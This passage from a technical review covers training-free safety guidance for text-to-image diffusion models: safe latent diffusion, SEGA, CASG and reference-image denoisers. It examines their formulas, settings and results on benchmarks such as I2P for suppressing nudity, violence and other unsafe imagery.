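This is Liu and colleagues' negation formula with $w = s$. Putting the same concept in the negative-prompt field gives $\epsilon(n) + s\,(\epsilon(p) - \epsilon(n))$, which differs only in its first term. This explains why Schramowski and colleagues found that their strongest setting, where the mask is on almost everywhere, often changes images about as much as a negative prompt does.

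### Warm-up and momentum

The sampler can delay applying the safety term. During a warm-up of $\delta$ steps, it computes the term but leaves it out, so the prompt alone determines the image's layout. A longer warm-up limits safety guidance to finer details. Schramowski and colleagues recommend a warm-up of 5 to 20 steps, and never more than half of the total.

A late start has an obvious cost, because by then the unsafe content may already fill much of the image. Momentum is meant to make up for this. The sampler keeps a running average $\nu$ of past safety terms and adds a share of it to the current one:

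$$\gamma_t = \mu_t \odot \big(\epsilon(n) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big) + s_m\,\nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m\,\nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_t$$

The average starts at zero and builds up during the warm-up, even though the safety term isn't yet in use. The momentum scale $s_m$ sets how much of the average the sampler adds, and $\beta_m$ sets how slowly the average changes.

If the first part of the safety term has the same value $b$ at every step for a given element, the whole term approaches $b/(1-s_m)$. With Medium's momentum scale of 0.3, this limit is $1.43b$, and the term has nearly reached it when the ten-step warm-up ends. The two strongest settings use a scale of 0.5, which makes the limit $2b$. Under Strong, the term has already reached $1.68b$ when it first takes effect, after seven steps.

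Clipping limits $\mu$ to 1, but momentum can double the total guidance where the push is steady. Yu and Moon argue that the clipping leaves too little force for highly unsafe prompts even at the strongest setting, which is right about $\mu$ alone. When the prompt is very close to the concept, a net push away from it requires a weight above $s$ on the negative term. Clipping alone keeps that weight at or below $s$, but momentum can raise it to as much as $2s$.

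Momentum also continues the guidance at an element for a while after the mask switches off there. The running average halves in a little over one step under Medium and in about four steps under Strong.

### Four settings

Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings because what counts as acceptable depends on who is using the generator. They describe a range of needs from those of a professional artist to those of a four-year-old.

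| Setting | Warm-up $\delta$ | Safety scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum scale $s_m$ | Momentum decay $\beta_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 steps | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | none |
| Medium | 10 steps | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 steps | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 steps | 5000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

They call the threshold the most important of these parameters. A higher threshold catches more unsafe content but alters more of the picture, and they recommend values between 0 and 0.03. Max uses 1.0, which includes nearly every element. It also falls outside their recommended ranges for the safety scale (100 to 3000) and the warm-up, so it is better understood as a deliberate extreme.

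Raising the safety scale has less effect than its large values suggest, because it only lowers the difference at which the factor reaches 1, from 0.005 under Weak to 0.0002 under Max. Setting it high therefore does little harm. A shorter warm-up lets the guidance change the composition, which helps when the unsafe content is the main subject of the image but does unnecessary damage when it is a detail. More momentum removes large unsafe areas more thoroughly, but images are likely to show obvious artefacts when the momentum scale is above 0.5.

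The Weak setting is usually enough to suppress superficial blood splatters, while severe injuries need a stronger one. Weak may suppress nudity in plainly pornographic images but leave it in an oil painting, which an adult artist may want and a child's guardian may not. When the prompt leads to a naked figure, Medium tends to add something like a bikini, and Strong and Max add more clothing, up to a dress.

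Schramowski and colleagues write that strong enough parameters can reduce inappropriate content to zero, but Yu and Moon show images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 that stay unsafe under the Max setting. Schramowski and colleagues also recommend running an output classifier in sensitive applications, such as those for children, which seems right for any provider that cannot tolerate a few failures.

Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the documentation for the original pipeline, lists default values that match the Medium setting. It also describes an output field that contains the concept the pipeline suppressed. This fits a request from Schramowski and colleagues, who worried about covert censorship and urged anyone using the method to state openly what it suppresses. Hugging Face has since deprecated the pipeline. People can still run it, but the company no longer tests it or accepts changes.

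The method leaves the negative-prompt field free for users, but one feature of the code undercuts this advantage. In MindSpore Lab's port, the user's negative prompt takes the place of the empty prompt throughout, including inside the safety term. Calling the user's text $u$, the result wherever the factor is 1 is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(u) + s\,\big(\epsilon(p) - \epsilon(n)\big)$$

In ordinary use at $s = 7.5$, the user's negative prompt has a weight of −6.5. Here its weight is +1, so the software no longer steers those elements away from what the user wanted to avoid. This probably affects at least half of the latent image under Medium and nearly all of it under Max.

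### The I2P benchmark

To measure this, Schramowski and colleagues needed prompts that produce unsafe images without sounding unsafe. They used Lexica, a search engine for images made with Stable Diffusion, which stores the prompt behind each image. In September and October 2022, they searched for 26 keywords and phrases covering seven categories and collected the prompts of the top 250 images for each search term. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained, and these make up I2P. Lexica ranks images by how well they match the search term, so a prompt with harmless wording could enter the set if its image looked violent or sexual. This is probably why word filters do so badly on I2P.

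They generated ten images per prompt, about 47,000 for each setting, and counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. Q16 had learned from photographs that people in the United States rated on a scale from immoral to moral. Those photographs included little explicit nudity, so the researchers added NudeNet to cover it. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the shares of inappropriate images were:

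| Category | Unguided | Negative prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Sexual content | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Shocking images | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
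| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Overall | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Every setting reduces the share of unsafe images in every category, and Max cuts the overall share by about three quarters. A plain negative prompt with the same list of terms works about as well as Medium. The more complicated method is therefore justified only at Strong and Max, unless Medium changes the images less than the negative prompt does.

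The detectors' false alarms make the true rates uncertain. If the false-positive rate is near 9%, as Schramowski and colleagues estimate, and the detectors miss nothing, the true rates would be about 33% unguided, 10% with a negative prompt, 11% under Medium, 4% under Strong and close to zero under Max. These corrected rates make the method look better than the raw ones do. But the 9% estimate seems to depend partly on assuming that most of the images flagged under Max were harmless, so it can't be evidence that Max works almost perfectly.

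Averages also hide the prompts on which guidance fails. Schramowski and colleagues estimated the share of inappropriate images for the worst of 25 prompts from the set. On average, it is 96% without guidance, 72% under Strong and 60% under Max. For a provider with many users, these figures are more worrying than 0.09, though false alarms inflate them too, since the worst of 25 prompts will often be one that the detectors misjudge. For the worst of 200 prompts from the "shocking" category, the estimate is close to 100% even under Max.

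### How well the results hold up

Yu and Moon ran the same settings on the same prompts and model, and averaged the rates of four detectors, including Q16, NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker. They also measured how much each method changed the images using LPIPS, a perceptual distance between the guided image and its unguided counterpart.

| Method, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Flagged as unsafe | Change to the image (LPIPS) |
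|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 25.16% | none |
| Negative prompt | 14.68% | 0.45 |
| Weak | 19.45% | 0.17 |
| Medium | 15.27% | 0.34 |
| Strong | 11.56% | 0.45 |
| Max | 9.97% | 0.56 |

The order is the same as in the original paper. The reduction under Max is smaller, at about 60%, but an average over four detectors isn't directly comparable with a count of images that either of two detectors flagged. The last column adds evidence that the first results lacked. Medium suppresses nearly as much as a negative prompt with clearly smaller changes, and Strong suppresses more with changes of the same size. So the mask and the warm-up do seem to help, despite the odd way the mask selects its elements. These results don't carry over to prompts written by attackers, for which Yu and Moon found much higher rates. The stronger settings also lower image quality somewhat by automatic measures.

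Members of the original group later ran I2P on eleven models in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023). They did not test safe latent diffusion, but they did test plain negative prompts with the same concept list. Between 31% and 55% of the unguided images were inappropriate, and a negative prompt lowered the share for every model, to between 6% and 40%. MultiFusion, which combines the image-generating part of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a stronger text encoder, had the best result. Its share fell from 31% to 6%, while the share for Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself fell from 38% to 16%. Brack and colleagues credit the encoder. Safe latent diffusion uses the same kind of prediction for the concept, so a better encoder would presumably help it too.

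For sexual prompts on unguided Stable Diffusion 1.4, the first paper reports 35% and the second 29%, even though both used the same prompts and the same two detectors. A gap of a few percentage points between methods from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one method works better.

Brack and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the benchmark. Its prompts all come from Stable Diffusion users, who may differ from the users of other products, and its detectors were not designed for generated images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, arguing that many older prompt sets, including I2P, rely on automatic labels that no person has checked, and that the prompts are so unclear that unsafe images result largely from ambiguity and chance. In their comparison, 32.0% of the images from I2P prompts were risky, against 74.1% for their own set.

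Zhang and colleagues partly created that gap by having a language model rewrite their prompts for clarity and then dropping those that failed to produce the intended content in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Their set is better for testing clear requests for unsafe content. I2P still seems better for testing unsafe images that users didn't clearly ask for, and real prompts do have the vagueness that Zhang and colleagues criticise.

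### The "[country] body" test

In one experiment in the original paper, Schramowski and colleagues tested how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces unsafe content that users have no reason to expect. They used prompts of the form "[country] body", such as "japanese body", for 50 countries. They generated 100 images for each country with the same seeds and settings, and used NudeNet to count the explicit ones. Across all countries, an average of 35% of the images were explicit. Japan had the highest rate, at over 75%.

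The pattern comes from the training data. Among the 100 training images closest to the phrase "japanese body", about 90% showed explicit nudity, while the average for the 50 countries was 22%. The model had learned to connect a nationality with pornography, so even a neutral prompt could produce explicit images.

With the Strong setting, Japan's share fell to 12.0% and the average to 9.25%, so Japan went from more than twice the average to about 1.3 times it. However, countries with higher shares of nudity before still tended to have higher shares afterwards. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of percentages, which would be 1 if their rank order had stayed the same, was 0.52 and statistically significant.

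This is roughly what one would expect from how the method works. The concept text is the same for every country, and the formula doesn't compare groups, so a prompt that starts out much closer to nudity will usually end up somewhat closer too. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that guidance can reduce such a bias, but developers still have to find it first, and preferably fix it in the data.

Their figures for Stable Diffusion 2.0 show the effect of filtering its training data. On the country prompts, filtering alone brought the average down to 12%, compared with 9% for guidance on the unfiltered 1.4 model, and the two together brought it down to 6%. On I2P as a whole, filtering alone made no difference, with 40% of unguided images from version 2.0 inappropriate, against 39% from version 1.4. The filter targeted only sexual content, and even in that category the share fell only from 35%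 to 29%. Adding guidance at the Max setting lowered the overall figure for version 2.0 to 10%.

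## Semantic guidance, which adds and removes several concepts at once

Safe latent diffusion takes one concept text with one set of parameters, and it only pushes the image away from that concept. Largely the same group soon generalised it into semantic guidance, or SEGA. *SEGA* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) presents the method mainly as a tool for editing images while they form. The user lists several concepts and chooses whether the picture should show more or less of each. In one example, the prompt is "a portrait of a king", and removing "male" while adding "female" gives a queen.

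### One direction and one mask per concept

For each concept $e_i$, the network makes one more noise prediction from the current noisy image. The difference $\psi_i = \epsilon(e_i) - \epsilon(\varnothing)$ is the concept's direction. SEGA adds a masked multiple of each direction to ordinary classifier-free guidance:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(p) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big) + \sum_i \sigma_i\, g_i\; m_i \odot \psi_i$$

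The sign $\sigma_i$ is +1 to add a concept and −1 to remove it, and $g_i$ is the concept's own scale. The mask $m_i$ has one entry for each number in the latent image:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\psi_i| \ge \eta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\eta_i$ is a chosen percentile of $|\psi_i|$ at that step. At the 95th percentile, the guidance changes only the 5% of elements that respond most to the concept.

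Each concept also has its own warm-up. Momentum works as in safe latent diffusion, but it has a single setting for all concepts and takes effect only after the longest warm-up. Hugging Face's pipeline documentation, *Semantic Guidance*, gives defaults of 5 for the scale, 10 steps for the warm-up and 90% for the percentile. According to *SEGA*, a percentile of 95% or more is enough for most edits, while style changes need 80% to 90%. Scales of 3 or 4 make subtle changes, and values above 20 often cause no visible damage.

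The mask relies on Brack and colleagues' finding that the values of $\psi_i$ roughly follow a Gaussian, and that the 1% to 5% of elements in its two tails were enough to make the desired change. This isn't obvious, since the largest 5% of values by magnitude in a Gaussian account for only about 28% of the sum of squares. When they added "glasses" to a portrait, the selected elements were mostly where the glasses appeared.

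### Why a percentile isolates a concept better

Safe latent diffusion's threshold depends on the sign of $\epsilon(p) - \epsilon(n)$ and typically selects half of the latent image or more. SEGA's mask compares the concept with the empty prompt and selects the elements where the concept text itself changes the prediction most, in either direction. The share of selected elements is fixed, so a stronger setting can't spread the guidance over the whole picture unless someone lowers the percentile that sets this share.

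Because the mask always selects the top 5% of elements, SEGA pushes those elements away from "nudity" at full scale even in a landscape with nobody in it. The mask determines where the guidance acts but cannot switch it off. The formula still lacks the posterior odds, which would make the push vanish when the concept is absent.

The mask also limits how well SEGA can suppress content that the prompt explicitly requests. If the prompt is identical to the forbidden text, SEGA's default scale of 5 is too low to outweigh a guidance scale of 7.5, even at the elements the mask selects. The other elements follow the forbidden text at full strength, whatever SEGA's scale.

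The better mask seems to bring a modest gain. When Yu and Moon ran SEGA on I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.4, their detectors flagged 13.94% of the images on average, and the perceptual change (LPIPS) was 0.32. Both figures are slightly better than those for safe latent diffusion's Medium setting. A plain negative prompt suppressed about as much unsafe content but changed the images considerably more.

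### Removing a beard and adding glasses

For example, a user generating a portrait of a bearded man with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 512 by 512 pixels might remove "beard" and add "glasses", both with a scale of 5 and the percentile at 95%. Each mask selects about 819 of the 16,384 elements in the latent image. If the masks don't overlap, the two edits change about 1,638 elements, or 10%. If the masks overlapped only by chance, they would share about 41 elements, and the edits would change about 1,597.

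The next table shows four made-up elements at a guidance scale of 7.5. The first three columns of numbers are differences from the empty prompt's prediction. The example uses a cut-off $\eta$ of 0.03 for the beard and 0.04 for the glasses.

| Element | Prompt | "Beard" | "Glasses" | Prompt guidance | Removing the beard | Adding glasses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chin | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | +0.150 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.100 |
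| Eye | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.225 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.075 |
| Cheek | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.05 | +0.075 | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.525 |
| Background | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.150 | 0 | 0 | −0.150 |

At the chin and the eye, only one edit applies. At the cheek, both masks are on and the two terms add up, though with other values they could cancel. In the background, the prediction is the same as it would be without SEGA, but only for this step, because the network makes its next prediction from an image that has already changed and the sampler computes new masks each time.

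Users can match the percentile to the size of the thing they want to change. The sample code in ml-research's own repository, *semantic image editing*, changes 1% of the latent elements for a smile, 2.5% for glasses, 4% for a beard and 7.5% for curly hair, or at most 15% in total. Nudity often fills much more of a picture than a smile, so a safety setting probably needs a lower percentile than most edits.

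Each concept requires one more prediction per step. The beard and glasses example needs four predictions instead of the usual two, which doubles the computation, and a provider with separate terms for seven unsafe categories would need nine. Reusing a stored direction can sometimes avoid the extra predictions. Brack and colleagues computed the direction for "glasses" once and applied it to other prompts, but this worked only when the images started from the same noise and had a similar composition.

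### How well it adds and removes

The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the prompt "an image of the face of a random person". Brack and colleagues generated 250 faces, edited ten attributes, and had three people judge each attribute in each image. SEGA added an attribute successfully in 95.0% of cases and removed one in 92.1%. The removal rate is based on fewer images, and only six faces had glasses to remove. Removal was less reliable for beards, baldness and grey hair, which usually became less pronounced but remained in 10% to 17% of the images.

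Each edit succeeded almost as often when four were applied at once as it did alone. Glasses, a smile, curls and a beard appeared together in 90.7% of 55 images. A second combination removed a smile and added make-up, a hat and a female appearance, and all four edits succeeded in 75.6% of 45 images. These joint rates are lower than the single-attribute rates can explain, probably because images on which the judges disagreed counted as failures. The results still support the claim that the concepts interfere little with one another, at least for facial features that mostly occupy different places.

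Image quality also seemed to improve. The FID against real photographs of faces fell from 117.73 to 59.86, and Brack and colleagues noticed that the extra guidance often removed artefacts. However, FID comes out too high for small sets of images, and the unedited set had only 250, so some of the drop may come from the edited set being larger.

Removing whole objects from a scene was much harder. SEGA succeeded in 30% of these tests, against 35% for the method of Liu and colleagues and 5% for Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits an image through its cross-attention layers. All three tended to remove some of the objects but not all of them. That may be good enough for a user who wants a less crowded street, but a safety filter has failed if it leaves one of three naked figures in the image. SEGA did keep the rest of the picture more intact than Liu and colleagues' method. When both had made an edit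 successfully, people judged SEGA's image closer to the original in 83% of comparisons and the other image closer in 13%.

Brack and colleagues also tested SEGA on inappropriate content, using I2P and the concept list from safe latent diffusion. They chose parameters that gave results similar to that method's Strong setting. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of inappropriate images fell from 38% to 11%. Sexual content had the lowest remaining rate, at 4%, and shocking images the highest, at 19%. In DeepFloyd-IF, which works directly on pixels instead of a latent image, the share fell from 38% to 15%. The method therefore also works in a quite different design, as long as the model uses classifier-free guidance.

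Anyone who runs the software can change the sign $\sigma_i$, so SEGA can also be used to steer images toward inappropriate content, as Brack and colleagues point out.

### Eleven models compared

In *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, Brack and colleagues also included SEGA in a comparison of eleven models on I2P. They generated over 1.5 million images for it. The last column gives the expected share of inappropriate images for the worst of 25 prompts.

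| Model | Unguided | Negative prompt | SEGA | SEGA, worst of 25 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38% | 16% | 12% | 69% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38% | 16% | 11% | 68% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 36% | 14% | 11% | 68% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 35% | 13% | 9% | 61% |
| Dreamlike Photoreal | 33% | 14% | 10% | 69% |
| Epic Diffusion | 36% | 14% | 11% | 67% |
| Cutesexyrobutts | 51% | 29% | 17% | 72% |
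| AltDiffusion | 34% | 12% | 12% | 63% |
| MultiFusion | 31% | 6% | 4% | 41% |
| Paella | 55% | 40% | 27% | 89% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 38% | 19% | 15% | 84% |

SEGA did better than the negative prompt on ten models and equally well on AltDiffusion. Its lead was largest on the two models that produced the most inappropriate images without either method. One of them, Cutesexyrobutts, is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to produce sexualised images, and SEGA cut its rate of inappropriate images on the sexual prompts from 44% to 17%. The other is Paella, whose high rate surprised Brack and colleagues because it was trained on data from the same collection as most of the other models.

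The setup of the comparison somewhat favours SEGA, because the researchers tuned its parameters to match the Strong setting of safe latent diffusion but ran the negative prompt with each model's default implementation. They also judged the changes to the images only by looking at examples. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Yu and Moon measured nearly equal suppression, and SEGA changed the images less, so its advantage is probably more in preserving the picture than in removing more unsafe content.

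Brack and colleagues also use the results to argue for keeping inappropriate material in the training data. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained further from version 2.0 with a looser data filter, but it produced inappropriate images slightly less often, both unguided and with SEGA. That fits the argument, but the differences are only one or two percentage points, and the extra training could explain them just as well. The result for MultiFusion, with its stronger text encoder, is better evidence that understanding the concept matters.

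The main remaining failure, shown in the last column, is that for most of the models the worst of 25 prompts still gives inappropriate images more than 60% of the time with SEGA. Q16's false alarms inflate these figures, but the guidance clearly works poorly on some prompts. The study also used all twenty unsafe terms as a single concept, so it doesn't test whether separate directions for violence, nudity and the other categories would work better. The ability to use separate directions is the feature that most distinguishes SEGA from its predecessor.

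### What came after SEGA

Most methods built directly on SEGA are editing tools. *LEDITS* (2023) combined it with a technique that recovers the noise from which a model would produce a given photograph, allowing people to edit real pictures. *LEDITS++* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) made this faster and improved the mask. It takes the cross-attention layers' map of where the concept's words fit the image, keeps the highest values, and changes an element only if both this map and SEGA's percentile cutoff select it. The attention map roughly locates the right region, and SEGA's finer-grained mask picks up outlines.

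*LEDITS++* tested its masks by comparing them with the outlines of labelled objects in COCO photographs. The combination clearly beat either mask alone and came close to a model built for this task. SEGA's percentile alone therefore isolates a concept less well than the combination does. With SDXL, LEDITS++ carried out 87% of the edits in a benchmark of 120, which included removing objects. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* describes LEDITS++ as a pipeline for editing images with text, and its creators warn that people could use such editing to produce inappropriate or fake pictures.

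In *Fair Diffusion* (2023), a provider or user gives SEGA additional instructions so that a prompt such as "a photo of a firefighter" produces a more diverse set of people. The prompt itself stays the same.

SP-Guard, Yu and Moon's method, is the closest successor to SEGA for suppressing unsafe content. It keeps SEGA's percentile mask, set at 90%, and pushes harder at the selected positions where the prompt's direction resembles the unsafe concept's. It also scales the whole push by an estimate of how unsafe the prompt is. On I2P, 11.23% of its images were flagged and its LPIPS was 0.39, so it was safer than SEGA but changed the images more.

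SEGA seems to play little part in safety work now. Hugging Face has deprecated its SEGA pipeline, according to a later version of *Semantic Guidance*. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), a paper on safety guidance, builds its main experiments on safe latent diffusion and SAFREE, two safeguards that need no training. Those experiments still use Stable Diffusion 1.4.

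## Wording what the model should avoid

The sampler subtracts the model's prediction for a written description of what to avoid, and the wording of that description can determine whether the guidance works at all. Much of the work on safety guidance starts from the twenty terms that Schramowski and colleagues chose for safe latent diffusion. Even *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (2025), which trains a different kind of safeguard, uses the same twenty terms as its targets.

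About half of these terms concern violence or suffering, such as "brutality" and "blood". Only "sexual" and "nudity" refer plainly to sexual content, and a few, such as "theft" and "vandalism", have little to do with either. The network makes one noise prediction from the whole list, so the sampler subtracts a blend of all the terms. A developer can instead write a short list for one harm, which covers less but gives a more specific prediction.

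### One harm or all of them

In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with safe latent diffusion at its Max setting. They took 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark for video generators, and ran the guidance with the terms for one category, two categories, or all seven. They evaluated the images from the sexual prompts with NudeNet and those from the violent prompts with Q16.

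| Terms in the list | Harmful images, sexual prompts | Harmful images, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

On sexual prompts, the matching list removes nearly all the harmful images, but with the full list almost half of the prompts still produce them. That share is much higher than the 6% that Schramowski and colleagues reported for sexual content under Max. The T2VSafetyBench prompts are probably more direct requests for sexual content than those in I2P, and Xiang and colleagues counted any exposed body part that NudeNet detects, not only genitalia.

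The full list does much better on violent prompts, where only the violence list beats it, which fits the large number of violence terms it contains. A provider who replaced the full list with the sexual one would therefore suppress much more nudity but somewhat less violence. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the overall rate would still fall from 31.2% to 14.8%. Xiang and colleagues did not test the sexual and violence lists together, although many providers would want to use both.

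The "hate" list appears to make sexual prompts worse, but a rise of five points on 500 prompts is close to what chance could produce. To see how far the results depend on wording and software, Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with one term per category and with 42 terms, six per category. They also tried Stable Diffusion 3 and SAFREE, a safeguard that removes the unsafe part from the prompt's text vectors before sampling starts. These are the rates for sexual prompts:

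| Terms in the list | 7-term set | 20-term set | 42-term set | SAFREE | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 67.2% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| Sexual content | 12.2% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 32.6% | 7.8% |
| Hate | 72.7% | 72.4% | 67.4% | 72.6% | 50.2% |
| Hate and sexual content | 18.6% | 5.8% | 28.2% | 41.0% | 13.2% |
| All seven categories | 42.9% | 48.8% | 25.8% | 63.0% | 18.2% |

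The matching list gives the best result in every column. The increase with "hate" disappears with more detailed wording and on Stable Diffusion 3, so I conclude only that a list for the wrong harm doesn't protect against nudity, not that it increases it. The penalty for using the full list is also much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3.

The 42-term set is also too long for the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which reads at most 75 tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) besides a start and an end marker. With its commas, the full set comes to at least 89 tokens, and software normally cuts off the excess. The six terms on illegal activity come last, so they probably never reached the model.

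### Why the terms interfere with one another

Xiang and colleagues give two causes. The directions for different categories point different ways, so moving away from one harm can mean moving toward another. The directions also partly cancel when one list combines them.

A made-up example shows both effects, using directions with two numbers, the first for nudity and the second for hateful imagery. Suppose the sexual list gives the direction (1, 0) and the hate list gives (−0.2, 1). Subtracting the hate direction adds 0.2 of nudity. If a combined list gives the average of the two, (0.4, 0.5), subtracting it removes only 0.4 of nudity, compared with 1 for the sexual list alone.

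The evidence for the first cause is a plot of the category directions, reduced to three dimensions, in which some of them point in opposite ways and their relations change from step to step. For the second cause, Xiang and colleagues calculate how much of each category's direction $g_k$ the full list's direction $g_{\text{all}}$ retains. Their formula simplifies to

$$\frac{\langle g_{\text{all}},\, g_k\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{all}}\rVert\,\lVert g_k\rVert}$$

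which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. On sexual prompts it is notably low for the sexual category. This shows that the full list pushes in a rather different direction from the sexual list, but a cosine ignores length, so it can't show that anything has cancelled. The network also never adds up seven separate directions, because it reads the list as one text. A simpler explanation is that the few sexual terms have little influence on a text that is mostly about other things. That would fit the better result for the 42-term set, where six terms concern sexual content, but not the result for the 7-term set, which gives every category equal weight and still leaves 42.9%.

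### Picking the category at each step

The remedy that Xiang and colleagues propose is called Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance, or CASG. It keeps a separate list $h_i$ for each category. At every denoising step, the network makes a prediction for each list, and the sampler compares its direction with that of the user's prompt:

$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{g_i \cdot g_p}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}, \qquad g_i = \epsilon(h_i) - \epsilon(\varnothing), \qquad g_p = \epsilon(p) - \epsilon(\varnothing)$$

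The sampler picks the category with the highest cosine similarity and runs ordinary safe latent diffusion with only that category's list. It picks again at each step, so the category can change as the image forms. With SAFREE, CASG instead picks the category whose removal takes the most away from the prompt's text vectors.

The next table gives the share of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 that Q16 or NudeNet flagged as harmful. Unsafe Diffusion is a set of 904 prompts from users, and a language model wrote the CoProV2 prompts. For the results in the fourth column, GPT-4o reads each prompt once and chooses the category before sampling starts.

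| Prompt set | No guidance | Full list | GPT-4o chooses | CASG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 42.2% | 12.7% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 58.3% | 25.2% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52.3% | 15.7% | 20.1% | 9.8% |
| CoProV2 | 28.2% | 7.1% | not tested | 3.9% |

CASG does best on all four sets. On captions of everyday photographs, its images score about the same as those from safe latent diffusion with the full list. The benefit varies a lot by type of harm. On I2P, CASG cut the remaining harmful images by 61% for sexual content but by only 1% for harassment. It helped less with SAFREE, for example lowering the rate of harmful images on T2VSafetyBench from 41.5% to 37.5%.

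The main drawback is speed. On an H100 GPU, an image took 4.0 seconds with the full list and 10.3 seconds with seven separate categories. CASG also always picks exactly one category, even for a harmless prompt, so a prompt for a violent sexual scene gets a correction for only one harm at a time.

Letting GPT-4o choose requires no extra denoising predictions and gives most of the benefit on T2VSafetyBench, but it does worse than the full list on Unsafe Diffusion. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to misclassified prompts and to the choice staying fixed. Using the full list when the classifier is unsure seems sensible, though they did not test it.

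### Writing a list that works

Better wording alone may achieve much of CASG's gain. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the twenty terms with synonyms, the rate for safe latent diffusion on T2VSafetyBench fell from 25.2% to 14.8% without extra computation. More detailed terms lowered it to 19.1%, while more abstract ones raised it to 26.9%. Developers therefore have reason to try several wordings before adopting a more complicated method.

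Terms for visible things are a better choice than moral categories. "Hate" can look like almost anything, whereas "nudity" and "blood" have a recognisable appearance. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) supports this with a different technique, which learns a vector for each concept instead of using a written list. A single vector for "safety" was hard to learn, and adding one for "hate" improved safety but harmed image quality more. The final version kept only the vectors against sexual content and violence.

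For each harm that matters to the service, I would start with about half a dozen concrete terms. In the experiments above, the single phrase "sexual content" left 12.2% of the images harmful, while several terms reduced this to about 3%. I would then test every list on prompts for every harm, as in the first table, because a single average would hide a failure on one of them. For two harms, I would try a combined list first. If it does much worse than the separate lists, the service can run those as separate predictions, each of which adds about a second per image on the hardware above. The terms also have to fit within the encoder's token limit.

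### Using reference images instead of words

Some unwanted content is hard to put into words, such as one particular photograph that a model has memorised. Safe Denoiser, from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, steers the sampler away from a set of reference images. A denoiser here means the estimate of the finished image at a given step. Let $p$ be the probability that the current noisy image $x_t$ came from an unsafe picture. The ordinary estimate is then a weighted average of a safe and an unsafe one:

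$$E_{\text{data}} = (1-p)\,E_{\text{safe}} + p\,E_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Solving for the safe estimate gives

$$E_{\text{safe}} = E_{\text{data}} + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(E_{\text{data}} - E_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

For example, if the safe estimate for one number is −2, the unsafe one is +2 and $p$ is 0.25, the ordinary estimate is −1. The weight is again the posterior odds, ⅓, so the correction is ⅓ × (−1 − 2) = −1, which brings the estimate back to −2.

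In practice, the sampler approximates both unknown quantities, so the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. It replaces $E_{\text{unsafe}}$ with a weighted average of the reference images, giving the most weight to those closest to the current image. Computing the exact odds would require a comparison with every safe training image, often billions of them, so the sampler instead uses the average similarity to the references, multiplied by a constant that the developer tunes. It applies the correction only in the early steps, and only when the similarity reaches a threshold.

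To suppress nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Kim and colleagues used 515 nude images that the same model generated from I2P prompts. *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) later used the same images with a related method that adjusts how far the repulsion reaches based on the sample's distances from its nearest reference images. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of hostile prompts.

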